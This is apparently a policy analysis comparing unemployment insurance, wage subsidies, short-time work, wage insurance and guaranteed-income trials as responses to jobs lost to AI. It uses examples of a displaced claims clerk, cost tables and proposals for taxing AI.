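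In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost 75 per cent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for unemployment benefits. Some may not have qualified, or may have expected to find work within days, but Equitable Growth also blames confusing rules and complicated applications. It adds that the replacement rate, the share of previous wages that benefits cover, is 8.4 per cent lower for Black claimants than for white claimants, and that states with more Black workers tend to have stricter rules.

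### When the benefits run out

Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, used bank records to follow people while they were unemployed. Recipients' spending on everyday purchases fell by about 12 per cent when their benefits ended, even though they could foresee the date months ahead. Careful planners would have cut back gradually beforehand, but most recipients evidently either didn't or had nothing left to cut.

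Extra weeks of benefits are valuable to people who can't find work before their regular benefits run out. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, many claimants ran out of benefits before they found work, even after Congress had granted extensions. A lasting shock from automation would put more people in that position. A clerk who lost a job to automation, for example, may have to learn a different trade and compete with other clerks who lost their jobs in the same year.

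### The $600 supplement

Between April and July 2020 the federal government added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit, and in 2021 it added $300 a week. The clerk would have received $1,100 a week in the summer of 2020, $100 more than her old wage. Most unemployed Americans also received more than they had earned at work, so the 2020 supplement was an unusually strong test of whether generous benefits keep people from working.

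In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) used the accounts of millions of Chase bank customers to study how supplements to unemployment benefits affected job-finding. They measured how job-finding changed when a supplement began or ended, and compared workers whose benefits rose a lot because of the supplement with workers whose benefits rose less. Both methods showed only small effects on job-finding.

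The result is an elasticity, the percentage by which unemployment lasts longer when benefits rise by 1 per cent. It was 0.06 to 0.11 for the $600 supplement and 0.10 to 0.22 for the $300 one. The clerk's benefit rose by 120 per cent, so the first range implies that her search would last 7 to 13 per cent longer. If it would otherwise have taken 20 weeks, that adds one and a half to two and a half weeks. Together, the supplements explain about 5 per cent of the shortfall in employment during the pandemic.

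The payments had a much bigger effect on spending. Recipients spent 27 to 42 cents of each additional dollar within a month. While the $600 payments lasted, unemployed people spent more than they had before losing their jobs.

The pandemic supplements reduced job-finding less than earlier studies would have predicted. About half of the difference came from the supplements being temporary and arriving when few employers were hiring. A worker who took a job in June gave up a few weeks of extra money for a job that might last years. The same should be true of temporary supplements in other recessions. The rest of the difference came from circumstances specific to the pandemic, such as employers recalling staff when they reopened. Claims clerks laid off because of AI can't count on being recalled, and a supplement that lasted for years would give them more reason to put off taking a new job,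 so the effect on job-finding could be larger in an AI shock.

Congress also lengthened benefits, but the effect of this is harder to isolate. The best evidence comes from June 2021, when 22 states ended the pandemic programmes early. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues, 2021) followed people who had been on benefits in April. By early August, the share still receiving them had fallen by 35 percentage points relative to states that kept the programmes, and the share in work had risen by 4.4 points. About one more person found a job for every eight who lost benefits. Average spending fell by a fifth.

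### Late money and flat amounts

State agencies were overwhelmed in spring 2020, and some people waited weeks for their first unemployment payment while others who had lost their jobs at the same time got theirs immediately. Ganong and colleagues used these delays as one of their natural experiments. They found that people's spending rose in the week the money came, so those still waiting were cutting back until they were paid.

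Three new programmes made the agencies' work harder. As *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the National Employment Law Project (NELP), recounts, Congress created one for people who normally don't qualify for unemployment benefits, one for extra weeks of benefits and one for the weekly supplement. States ran them inconsistently, and the Labor Department had to revise its instructions several times. NELP campaigns for low-paid and unemployed workers.

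Congress wanted the supplement to raise benefits to roughly 100 per cent of previous pay. It chose a flat $600 a week because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a different amount for each person. A worker who used to earn $500 a week and qualified for $250 therefore got $850, or 170 per cent of her previous pay. An analyst who used to earn $150,000 a year and whose state capped her benefit at $500 a week got $1,100, or 38 per cent.

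The new programmes reached people whom the ordinary system misses. According to Equitable Growth, the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 per cent, but it was 90 per cent in California and 25 per cent in Florida. When the programmes ended, freelancers again had no cover.

### Mending the old system or adding one for AI

In October 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, proposed changes to unemployment insurance in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*. The plan would raise benefits and pay them for longer, make eligibility wider and more uniform, deliver benefits in ways that suit claimants, and improve the data used to help them find jobs. It would also change employers' incentives, because employers now gain by contesting claims that would raise their payroll tax.

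The institute has doubts about a separate programme for workers displaced by AI. Officials would have to decide who qualifies, which is as hard as it is for subsidies, and Congress would have to keep renewing the programme. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance, which included wage insurance, lapse in 2022. NELP also opposes adding a new layer to the old system, citing the confusion of 2020.

An opinion article in Newsday proposes another way to avoid asking what caused a layoff. Most spells of unemployment last less than ten weeks, while a few last a year or more, so the state would move claimants through tiers of benefits designed for short, medium and long spells. This would direct help to the people who turn out to need it. But the clerk might wait months for help designed for someone in her position unless officials could tell early that her occupation was shrinking.

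Equitable Growth supports larger unemployment benefits that last longer, but doubts that even a reformed system could cope with a broad, lasting loss of jobs. Unemployment insurance was designed to support people between jobs, which it can't do if they have no prospect of another job.

### Cash that continues after she finds a job

Unemployment insurance discourages work partly because it stops when a claimant takes a job, whereas a guaranteed income continues. If a hospital billing office offers a clerk $700 a week, the clerk would lose unemployment benefits by accepting but would keep a guaranteed income.

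| Payment | Weekly income without the job | Weekly income with the job | Gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | $500 | $700 | $200 |
| Unemployment insurance plus the $600 supplement | $1,100 | $700 | −$400 |
| Guaranteed income of $1,000 a month | $231 | $931 | $700 |

A guaranteed income can still reduce work, because people with more money can afford to work less. Economists call this the income effect. The clerk might turn down the hospital job and wait for a better one, or ask to work four days a week instead of five.

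### $1,000 a month in Texas and Illinois

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to finance, ran the largest recent American trial of cash payments. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports its effects on work. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, with household incomes of up to three times the federal poverty line. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 got $50 a month to keep them answering surveys. Household income had averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent.

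Recipients received $11,400 a year more in cash than the comparison group. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market, worked one to two hours a week less, and had about $1,800 a year less income from other sources. Partners and other adults at home cut their work by about as much. The household's other income fell by around 28 cents for every additional dollar of cash, so the average household was still about $8,200 a year better off. Both groups' wages were rising at the time, so recipients' earnings grew more slowly rather than falling. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients' household income was higher than the comparison group's in the second and third years only because of the payments.

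Vivalt and colleagues found little evidence that recipients of a guaranteed income used the security to train, start a business or wait for a better job, as supporters often hope. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. They earned no more degrees overall, though there were hints of an effect among the youngest. Their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8, yet the jobs that followed were no better, and the data rule out an hourly wage gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients spent most of the time freed from work on leisure.

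That is discouraging for the common argument that longer unemployment benefits let people find work that suits them better. Equitable Growth cites several studies in which longer benefits did this, particularly for low-income workers. Vivalt and colleagues describe the literature as mixed. Most earlier studies could judge a job only by its pay or how long it lasted, while Vivalt and colleagues also asked about working conditions.

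Recipients felt better in the first year. In the second and third years, their wellbeing was back at the comparison group's level, although the payments continued. They may have got used to the money, or it may have mattered more during the pandemic.

### €1,200 a month in Germany

Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) ran the study with the campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen, and about 140,000 private donors paid for it, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. Participants lived alone, were 21 to 40 years old and earned €1,100 to €2,600 a month, according to The Brussels Times' *Those receiving basic income do not work less*.

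Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, point out that theory alone can't settle how such a payment affects employment. It may lead people to quit, but it may also help them hold out for a job they will stay in. In the trial, recipients were no less likely to work than the comparison group and no more likely to change jobs. A few seem to have moved to part-time hours, though the shift was small enough to be chance. Bernhard and colleagues put the resulting loss of government revenue at about 7.5 per cent of the payments, or €90 out of each €1,200. Slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education.

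The gains in wellbeing were clearer in Germany than in the United States. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen*, found significantly better mental health and higher life satisfaction. Recipients gave almost 8 per cent of the money to charities or to family and friends.

### Finland's unemployed and Alaska's residents

Finland is the only one of these places where everyone chosen was out of work. In 2017 and 2018 the state paid €560 a month to 2,000 people aged 25 to 58 who had been on basic unemployment benefits. Officials picked them at random and did not let them refuse. The payment was about the same as the benefit it replaced, but recipients no longer had to show that they were looking for work, and they kept the money if they found a job.

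*Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen 2022) found no detectable change in the number of days basic income recipients worked in the first year, although taking a full-time job had become much more financially rewarding. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. But by then the government had tightened the rules for people on ordinary benefits, which affected the comparison group more, so the effect of the basic income can't be separated from that of the rule change. In a phone survey, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the comparison group. Fewer than a third of recipients and only a fifth of the comparison group responded, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who answered.

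Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident, including children, an annual dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. In 2019 the dividend was $1,606, so a family of four got $6,424. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no change in the share of people in work, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey (2016) estimate that without the dividend another 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans would be below the poverty line.

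### Why the effects on work differ

| Programme | Who was paid | Payment | Effect on work | Income or wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 Americans on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | Participation down 4.1 points, one to two hours a week less | Household about $8,200 a year better off; wellbeing higher in the first year only |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 single people with earnings | €1,200 a month for three years | None detected | Better mental health and life satisfaction |
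| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years, replacing benefits | None detected in the first year, about six days more in the second | Higher life satisfaction, from a survey few answered |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Almost every resident | $1,606 in 2019 | Employment unchanged, more part-time work | Less poverty |

Small payments are unlikely to affect employment much. Alaska's dividend in 2019 was worth $134 a month, less than a seventh of what OpenResearch paid. Vivalt and colleagues list other American trials that paid $333 or $400 a month and found no significant effect on employment.

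The trial's small size partly explains the German result. If 90 per cent of people like these would have been in work anyway, chance alone could easily move the share in work by 5 points in a group of 122, so the researchers could have missed a fall as large as the American one. The size of the payment can't explain the result, because €1,200 was at least 46 per cent of what any participant earned.

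It also matters who got the money. The German participants had jobs, and to work less they would have had to resign or ask for shorter hours. In the American trial, 42 per cent of participants had no job at the start, and someone already searching can search for longer. A third of participants lived with a partner, who could also work less. The Finns were no richer than before while they stayed out of work, so the income effect was close to zero. The only big change was that they gained more financially from taking a job. This made little difference, which suggests that money was not what kept most of them from working. Many had been unemployed for a long time, and employers may not have wanted to hire them.

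A payment that ends after three years gives people little reason to leave a career. OpenResearch's recipients could expect $36,000 in total, but the same monthly amount from age 25 to 65 would come to $480,000. The effects on income grew during the trial, which is another reason to think a permanent payment of this size would reduce work more than the trial did. Alaska's dividend is permanent but too small to test this.

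When a whole state gets money at once, people spend it locally, and shops and restaurants need more staff. This extra hiring may have offset some of the work Alaskans gave up. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties can't have noticeably raised local hiring. Neither they nor their neighbours had to pay for the programme, either. A national scheme would probably need higher taxes, which could change how much people work in ways that no donor-funded trial can measure.

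### Basic income as a response to AI in 2026

Ministers in Britain and Germany have begun to discuss basic income as an answer to AI, though neither government has adopted it. Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, said in January that disappearing industries would need a soft landing, with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong training (Rogelberg, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional*, 2026). Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was still considering the idea in October (*Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*, 2026).

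Chancellor Friedrich Merz was asked about basic income at a government summit in early November. He said that he had always been cautious and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that the country would have to think about many such questions in the next few years (Walsroder Zeitung, *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, 2026). *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income Security* (Mureithi, 2026), written for a network that promotes basic income, takes this as an acknowledgement that the idea deserves serious consideration, which is more than Merz said. It also cites Andrea Nahles, the head of the federal employment agency, who expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and to create a similar number. If she is right, Germany mainly needs to support people between jobs, which doesn't require a permanent income for everyone.

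In the United States, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly, has proposed an "AI Dividend" that would start automatically when economic indicators crossed set thresholds. Public stakes in AI companies and a tax on AI use would fund it. In a Semafor article, Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that trials of cash payments found less work, more leisure and no lasting gains in mental health. His summary is fair for the OpenResearch trial but not for the German one. The economist Ioana Marinescu favours unconditional payments because nobody knows how many people AI will displace or for how long, and would combine them with taxes that slow AI adoption.

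### What the trials have not tested

Americans have run 163 basic income pilots, 41 of them still active, according to the Stanford Basic Income Lab count that Rogelberg reported in early 2026. The pilots usually pay people on low incomes, whatever the reason for their poverty. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) looks for lessons in San Francisco Bay Area pilots that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A year is long enough to clear a debt or get through a job search, but short for learning a new occupation.

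No published trial appears to have given mid-career workers in a disappearing occupation an income close to their former pay. The usual $1,000 a month would replace 23 per cent of the clerk's old wage and 8 per cent of the analyst's. The OpenResearch and German trials also excluded anyone over 40. A 52-year-old clerk may have a mortgage, and has fewer years left to benefit from a new qualification.

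A proper test might choose 1,000 such clerks by lottery and pay them 80 per cent of their old wage for three years, whether or not they found work. The payments would cost about $125 million, compared with $36 million for the higher-paid group in the OpenResearch trial, which may be one reason nobody has run such a test. It could show how many clerks retrain, how many take lower-paid work, how many in effect retire early, and whether the money makes up for losing the job itself.

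The 2020 unemployment supplements came closest to this level of pay, but the extra $600 a week lasted only four months, and many recipients expected their employers to call them back. American wage insurance was for older workers who had permanently lost their jobs, but it paid them only after they found new ones.

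## How do subsidies and cash compare?

In the earlier example, new software allowed a company with 1,000 workers to cut 100 of them. The government spent $9.4 million on a general wage subsidy, which kept 40 of the 100 in their jobs for a year. The same money would pay each of the 100 threatened workers $94,000, or all 1,000 workers $9,400.

### The same $9.4 million, three ways

We treat the $50,000 that each worker costs as her pay and assume she pays a quarter of it in tax. We also assume that if the company dismisses her, she receives half her old pay, untaxed, for 26 weeks and finds no other work that year. She therefore takes home $37,500 if she keeps her job and $12,500 if she doesn't.

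Each saved job is worth $25,000 to the worker. The government also gains $25,000, because it avoids paying $12,500 in benefits and still collects $12,500 in tax. For 40 saved jobs, the government gains $1 million, which brings the subsidy's net cost to $8.4 million, or $210,000 per job.

Cash brings no such savings, and the government loses some tax revenue if recipients work less. In the OpenResearch trial, households' other income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar of cash they received. If the same happened here, the government would lose about $660,000 in tax.

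| Use of the $9.4 million | Jobs kept for a year | Gain to the threatened workers | Net cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 subsidy for each employee | 40 | $25,000 each for 40 people, nothing for 60 | $8.4 million |
| Cash for the 100 threatened workers | None | $94,000 each | $10.1 million |
| Cash for all 1,000 workers | None | $9,400 each | $10.1 million |

The subsidy delivers $1 million to threatened workers at a net cost of $8.4 million. A government that only wanted to make up their losses could pay each of the 100 workers $25,000, for about $2.7 million including the lost tax. Paying everyone $9,400 would cover little more than a third of a dismissed worker's loss, and 90 per cent of the money would go to people who kept their jobs. The subsidy is even less targeted, since about 96 per cent of it supports safe jobs.

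### What would reverse the ranking

The general subsidy does badly because only about one in 24 of the jobs it pays for would otherwise have disappeared. If the government could target it so that the share was one in five, each saved job would cost $50,000, or $25,000 after the savings on tax and benefits. That is slightly less than the cost of giving the worker the same gain in cash. If the share were two in five, the subsidy would pay for itself.

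These thresholds depend on how long she would have been out of work. If she would have found an equally well-paid job after six months, keeping her old one is worth only $6,250 to her and $18,750 to the government. The share must then be about two in five for the subsidy to match cash.

The comparison also depends on whether the subsidy prevents a layoff or postpones it. If a company dismisses a worker when a one-year subsidy ends, and she then spends six months looking for work, the government pays the same benefits a year later and she is hardly better off. A year's delay is much more valuable to a worker who would never have found another job. A persistent shock therefore makes the subsidy less likely to save a job permanently, but can make each year of employment more valuable.

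Short-time work looks better than the general subsidy on these figures. It costs $3 million to keep all 100 people employed, and the government saves $1.25 million in unemployment benefits. The wage bill falls by $5 million whether the company cuts hours or dismisses people, so tax revenue is the same either way. The government therefore spends $1.75 million more than it would with layoffs, and workers as a group receive that much more.

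In money alone, that is the same as handing out cash. Short-time work has an advantage only if the work returns, because 100 people then still have jobs.

### Wage-linked credits and negative income taxes

These calculations assume that wages stay the same, but a large programme can change them. A wage-linked credit, such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, pays only people who work. A negative income tax pays the most to people with no income and less as income rises, much like a guaranteed income limited to poorer households.

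In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, Rothstein (2010) simulated adding a small earned income tax credit (EITC) or a small negative income tax (NIT) to the American tax system of 1992. Both went to families with children and cost the same. The credit draws single mothers into work, so employers have more applicants and can offer lower pay, which lets them capture part of a payment meant for workers. The negative income tax leads some women to stop working, so employers have fewer applicants and have to pay more.

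| Change in women's after-tax incomes per $1 of public spending | Wage-linked credit | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| The payment itself | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Working more or less | +$0.09 | −$0.16 |
| Higher or lower wages | −$0.36 | +$0.55 |
| Total | +$0.73 | +$1.39 |

Women without children lose from the credit because they compete with single mothers for the same jobs but can't claim it. Rothstein estimates the gain to single mothers at 24 cents per dollar spent and the loss to single women without children at 23 cents.

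The ranking depends on how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages. Rothstein's main estimates use a demand elasticity of 0.3. If employers would instead hire any number of people at the going wage, extra applicants would not push pay down, and the credit would raise incomes by $1.39 per dollar, compared with $0.38 for the negative income tax.

That is an extreme case, and when Rothstein tried an elasticity of 1, the negative income tax still transferred more than a dollar to workers for each dollar spent. But estimates of the elasticity of labor demand vary widely. Studies of the minimum wage suggest it is low, while some studies of immigration suggest it is 2.5 or more.

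Watson (2020) re-estimated the credit's effects and got results close to Rothstein's. For each dollar of new spending, lower wages cost women 37 cents, and their net earnings rose by 78 cents. When the model allowed for wider effects across the labour market, the wage loss was 28 cents and the net gain was 93 cents. A minimum wage can limit this loss by stopping employers from cutting pay, as the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* (2015) and the Economic Policy Institute argue.

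AI could weaken the case for the negative income tax by making demand for labour more elastic. If software can do a clerk's job for $20,000, an employer who is short of clerks may buy the software instead of raising pay. A guaranteed income would then raise wages less than in Rothstein's figures. A wage-linked credit might raise employment more, because a small fall in pay could make a person cheaper than the software.

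Rothstein also leaves out the taxes that would pay for either scheme.

### Insuring jobs or insuring workers

In a recession, a government can top up the pay of people on short hours or support those who have lost their jobs. *Should We Insure Workers or Jobs during Recessions?* (Giupponi, Landais and Lapeyre, 2022) compares what an extra dollar of each benefit costs after people change their behavior in response.

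An extra dollar of unemployment insurance costs the government $1.50 to $2.50, mainly because people stay unemployed longer when benefits are more generous. An extra euro of Italian short-time work cost about €1.40 in the recession after 2008, while the Swiss short-time work scheme paid for itself.

In Italy, workers who lost their jobs before turning 50 could draw unemployment benefits for 8 months, and those who lost them later for 12. Layoffs jumped just after the fiftieth birthday, and the average time on benefits rose from 23 to 31 weeks. Subsidies for short-time work also had a threshold, based on earnings, and the average subsidy was 12 per cent higher for workers just above it. But these workers were no more likely to go on short time than colleagues just below it, probably because firms rarely negotiate hours with each worker separately.

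Unemployment benefits can be worth a higher cost if they go to people who need the money more, and Giupponi and colleagues think they do. People who lose their jobs lose far more income than people on short-time work. In a German survey during the pandemic, people on short-time work tended to have higher incomes and more to fall back on, while those on unemployment benefits were more often young, less educated or without a working partner.

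The low cost of short-time work also depends on unemployment benefits, because the state saves more by preventing a layoff when that layoff would have cost it more. It saves much less if the layoff comes a year later anyway, so the Italian and Swiss figures are probably too favourable for a persistent shock. The figures also come from a period when mostly large firms used short-time work, and hours are harder to check in small firms.

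The figures for unemployment insurance may overstate its drawbacks in a slump. The pandemic supplements lengthened job searches much less than earlier research would have predicted. When jobs are scarce, one person searching less also matters less, because someone else can take the job she didn't apply for. After Austria greatly extended benefits for one large group of workers, similar people who did not qualify found jobs faster. The same would apply if AI left many clerks competing for few openings and unemployment insurance or a guaranteed income led some of them to search less.

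Giupponi and colleagues conclude that governments need both short-time work, for large temporary shocks, and unemployment insurance, for lasting ones. Three years after going on short time, German workers had fully recovered their earnings. Italian workers in the same recession, whose employers faced a much longer slump, still earned about 30 per cent less than before.

### Paid work against equal cash

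So far the comparison has counted only money, but people may value a job for other reasons. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this in refugee camps in Bangladesh, where Rohingya refugees are barred from formal jobs and many have nothing to do. They randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, weekly cash of the same value, or neither. The job was a surveying task, according to their summary of the trial.

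Work improved psychological and social wellbeing substantially more than cash did. In the 2021 version of the study, Hussam and colleagues report that cash brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice recipients' initial savings. The benefits of work were concentrated among men. When the researchers offered workers the chance to continue temporarily without pay, 66 per cent accepted.

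This is unusually direct evidence, because the two groups received the same amount and differed only in whether they worked for it. But it may not apply to a dismissed clerk in Ohio, who can volunteer, study or look for another job. A refugee who gets cash has few other ways to occupy herself or earn others' respect. The German basic income trial improved mental health, although most participants already had jobs and the payment added to their wages.

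*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from many countries on people without ordinary jobs. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. They find that losing a job involuntarily harms life satisfaction and health by more than the lost income can explain, and that the harm grows with time. But people who chose to retire are generally content. Most lottery winners keep working, even after large wins.

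They conclude that universal basic income and similar payments are valuable but "highly insufficient" on their own. The comparison with retirees suggests, more narrowly, that cash works worst for people who wanted to keep working. A voluntary offer of $94,000 might suit a 62-year-old clerk who was thinking of retiring, but do much less for a 35-year-old colleague.

A subsidised job with little work to do may not provide the benefits that Hussam and colleagues measured. Suppose an insurer keeps a clerk on the payroll after software has replaced her work on claims. She still has colleagues, a routine and an answer when people ask what she does, but she may also know that nobody needs her work.

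Some evidence suggests that status alone has a large effect on wellbeing. Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. They are no longer breaking the social rule that working-age people should work. Citizens of the Gulf states, many of whom have held well-paid government jobs, also report high wellbeing. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60 per cent of their national workforce, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent.

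But the Gulf jobs also made people reluctant to accept ordinary private-sector wages and left them dependent on the state. A clerk who spends three years in a job with no work to do could have similar trouble moving to another job.

No published trial appears to have compared giving people a job with almost no work to do against giving them the same amount in cash. Until one does, the wellbeing argument is stronger for redeployment, hiring credits and public jobs, which give people something useful to do, than for subsidies that keep people in work that software has taken over. The argument also applies only to jobs that would not otherwise exist. In the $9.4 million example, 40 people would gain from staying at work, and the 60 whom the company dismissed would get neither a job nor cash.

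### A simulated economy with faster automation

Trials and studies of individual firms can't show how a policy would affect a whole economy over decades, so economists use models. D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring policy responses to labour-saving technologies*, simulate France up to 2050. They assume that from 2023 new technologies are much more likely to save labour, and compare three responses:

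- A basic income of €5,580 a year for every adult of working age, which replaces or reduces other benefits.
- A job guarantee, under which the state hires up to 300,000 unemployed people a year at the minimum wage.
- A shorter working week, which falls from 35 to 30 hours over five years with no loss of pay.

None of these is a wage subsidy, though the job guarantee comes closest because the state pays the whole wage and is also the employer. A wealth tax of up to 5 per cent helps fund the first two.

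In the model, spending drives output, and the economy does not return to full employment by itself. More money for workers therefore creates jobs, which favours all three policies. Employers pay for the shorter week, because hourly pay has to rise by about 17 per cent to keep weekly pay the same.

Unemployment in 2050 is 5.6 per cent with the job guarantee, 9.6 per cent with the shorter week and 11.6 per cent with the basic income. The rate is lowest with the job guarantee because only that policy hires the unemployed directly. The basic income reduces inequality fastest, but the job guarantee reduces it further by 2050, once its spending has grown. Both leave a budget deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP, even with the wealth tax. The shorter week lowers the deficit because it raises tax revenue and costs the state nothing.

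The results for the shorter week are the least convincing for jobs that AI can do. Firms in the model consider labour costs when they choose new technology, but the model was not built around software that could replace a clerk at a third of her cost. A 17 per cent rise in her hourly pay would give an insurer even more reason to buy such software. The basic income in the simulation is only €465 a month, so the results are of little use for judging a payment that people could live on.

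Combining the policies worked better than using any one alone. With both the job guarantee and the shorter week, simulated unemployment in 2050 was 5 per cent or less, and the deficit stayed below 4 per cent of GDP. The model did not include the wellbeing of people in guaranteed jobs or how useful those jobs would be.

### Reach, speed and fraud

Retention subsidies and ordinary American unemployment insurance usually don't cover new graduates, freelancers or people who left work to care for a relative. A hiring credit can help graduates and carers, but it can't help freelancers unless they give up freelancing. Only a guaranteed income could reach all three groups without requiring an employer to hire them.

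The Warner bill would partly close this gap. Besides grants to employers, the version before the U.S. Senate would fund small pilot projects on wage insurance, unemployment benefits and portable benefits, which workers keep when they change jobs. It also counts students as workers.

In a sudden shock, the fastest payment is usually one the country already makes, though even unemployment insurance took weeks to reach some Americans in 2020. The government could pay a guaranteed income very quickly once it had everyone's bank details, because it wouldn't have to assess anyone's job or hours. Collecting those details during a crisis would take time.

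The schemes are also open to different kinds of fraud. A dishonest claimant could fake lost hours under short-time work, new duties under a redeployment credit, or joblessness under unemployment insurance. Wage insurance is easier to police because payroll records show both the old wage and the new one. Under a universal payment, claimants could fake little except their identity and residence, but if the payment were limited to poorer households, administrators would also have to detect hidden income.

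### Bargaining and changing occupation

A retention subsidy gives a worker some leverage, because her employer loses the money if she resigns. But she can't take the subsidy to another employer, and if her current employer would dismiss her without it, she has little leverage once it ends. Wage insurance gives her less reason to bargain over pay in a new job. If it covers half the gap between her old and new pay, a $1,000 raise reduces her benefits by $500.

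Unemployment insurance lets a worker turn down a bad offer until her benefits run out. Guaranteed income lets her do this without a deadline, and also makes it easier to leave a job she dislikes. Yet recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not end up in better-paid jobs. This is consistent with Rothstein's result, in which a negative income tax raised wages by reducing the number of people looking for work across the whole market. The trial paid 1,000 people, which is too few to have that effect.

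People who live on a government payment are also vulnerable if a later government cuts it, and by then they may have few marketable skills. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that people who depend financially on a husband or wife can find it harder to leave an unhappy marriage.

Suppose the clerk wants to spend two years training as a nurse. Short-time work and retention subsidies require her to stay employed by the insurer, and wage insurance pays her nothing until she has a new job. Unemployment benefits may end long before the course does, and often require her to be available for work. A guaranteed income would continue throughout, but $1,000 a month wouldn't cover the living costs of most people with a mortgage, whereas a one-off payment of $94,000 would.

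### Who pays when payrolls shrink

Most of these schemes rely on taxes that automation can reduce. When a company replaces 100 clerks with software, it stops paying payroll tax on their wages just as they begin to claim benefits. American states may later raise the company's tax rate because of the layoffs, but that rate applies to a smaller payroll.

The wider problem is that most governments tax labour more heavily than capital. If income moves from wages to profits,

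lost revenue = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour's share

where the lost revenue and labour's share are both fractions of national income. With a rate of 40 per cent on labour and 25 per cent on capital, a fall in labour's share from 60 to 55 per cent of national income costs the government 0.75 per cent of national income.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how automation would affect public budgets in the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and the economy grows by 12 per cent. Tax revenue rises, but by less than the economy. If public services keep up with demand, the budget deficit grows by nearly 1 per cent of national income.

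It would shrink by about 1.5 per cent if governments held public services at their current level. If voters accepted that, growth from AI could free up money for displaced workers. But the model leaves out rising unemployment and assumes that cash benefits grow only as fast as the economy. A large new programme of subsidies or cash would be an additional cost. Governments would also lose more revenue if the profits went to foreign owners, which is a realistic prospect for countries that buy their AI from abroad.

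*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers a more extreme case, in which AI can do every essential task. Most income would then go to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital, so a payroll tax would raise little and a basic income would have to come from taxes on capital. The paper also considers giving everyone a share of the capital itself. Ownership is very concentrated today. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under complete equality and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for holdings of public shares.

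### A token tax and a levy on AI infrastructure

One of several proposals in Congress to raise money from AI is Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which went to two House committees in August. According to Osmonbekov, an AI company would pay the higher of 2 per cent of the value of the tokens it sells or 3 per cent of its AI revenue. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and would rise as unemployment climbs above that level. A company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

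The money would create public jobs rather than fund cash payments or subsidies to private employers. Because the tax rate is linked to unemployment, tax revenue would grow when more people need help. But a national programme would require very large AI sales. Paying one million people $1,000 a month costs $12 billion a year, and a 3 per cent tax would need $400 billion of sales to raise that much.

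Casar's office says the tax would also save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automation. At these rates, it would save few. If an insurer's software costs $20,000 a year and the seller passes on the whole 3 per cent, the price rises by about $600. That reduces the subsidy needed to keep the clerk in the earlier example from 50 to 49 per cent of the cost of employing her.

The Warner bill would raise money for the fund for affected workers by ending a tax break for AI data centres, rather than by taxing the use of AI. The tax break, called bonus depreciation, lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment from taxable profits in the year they buy it. The Treasury would transfer the extra revenue to the fund for five years.

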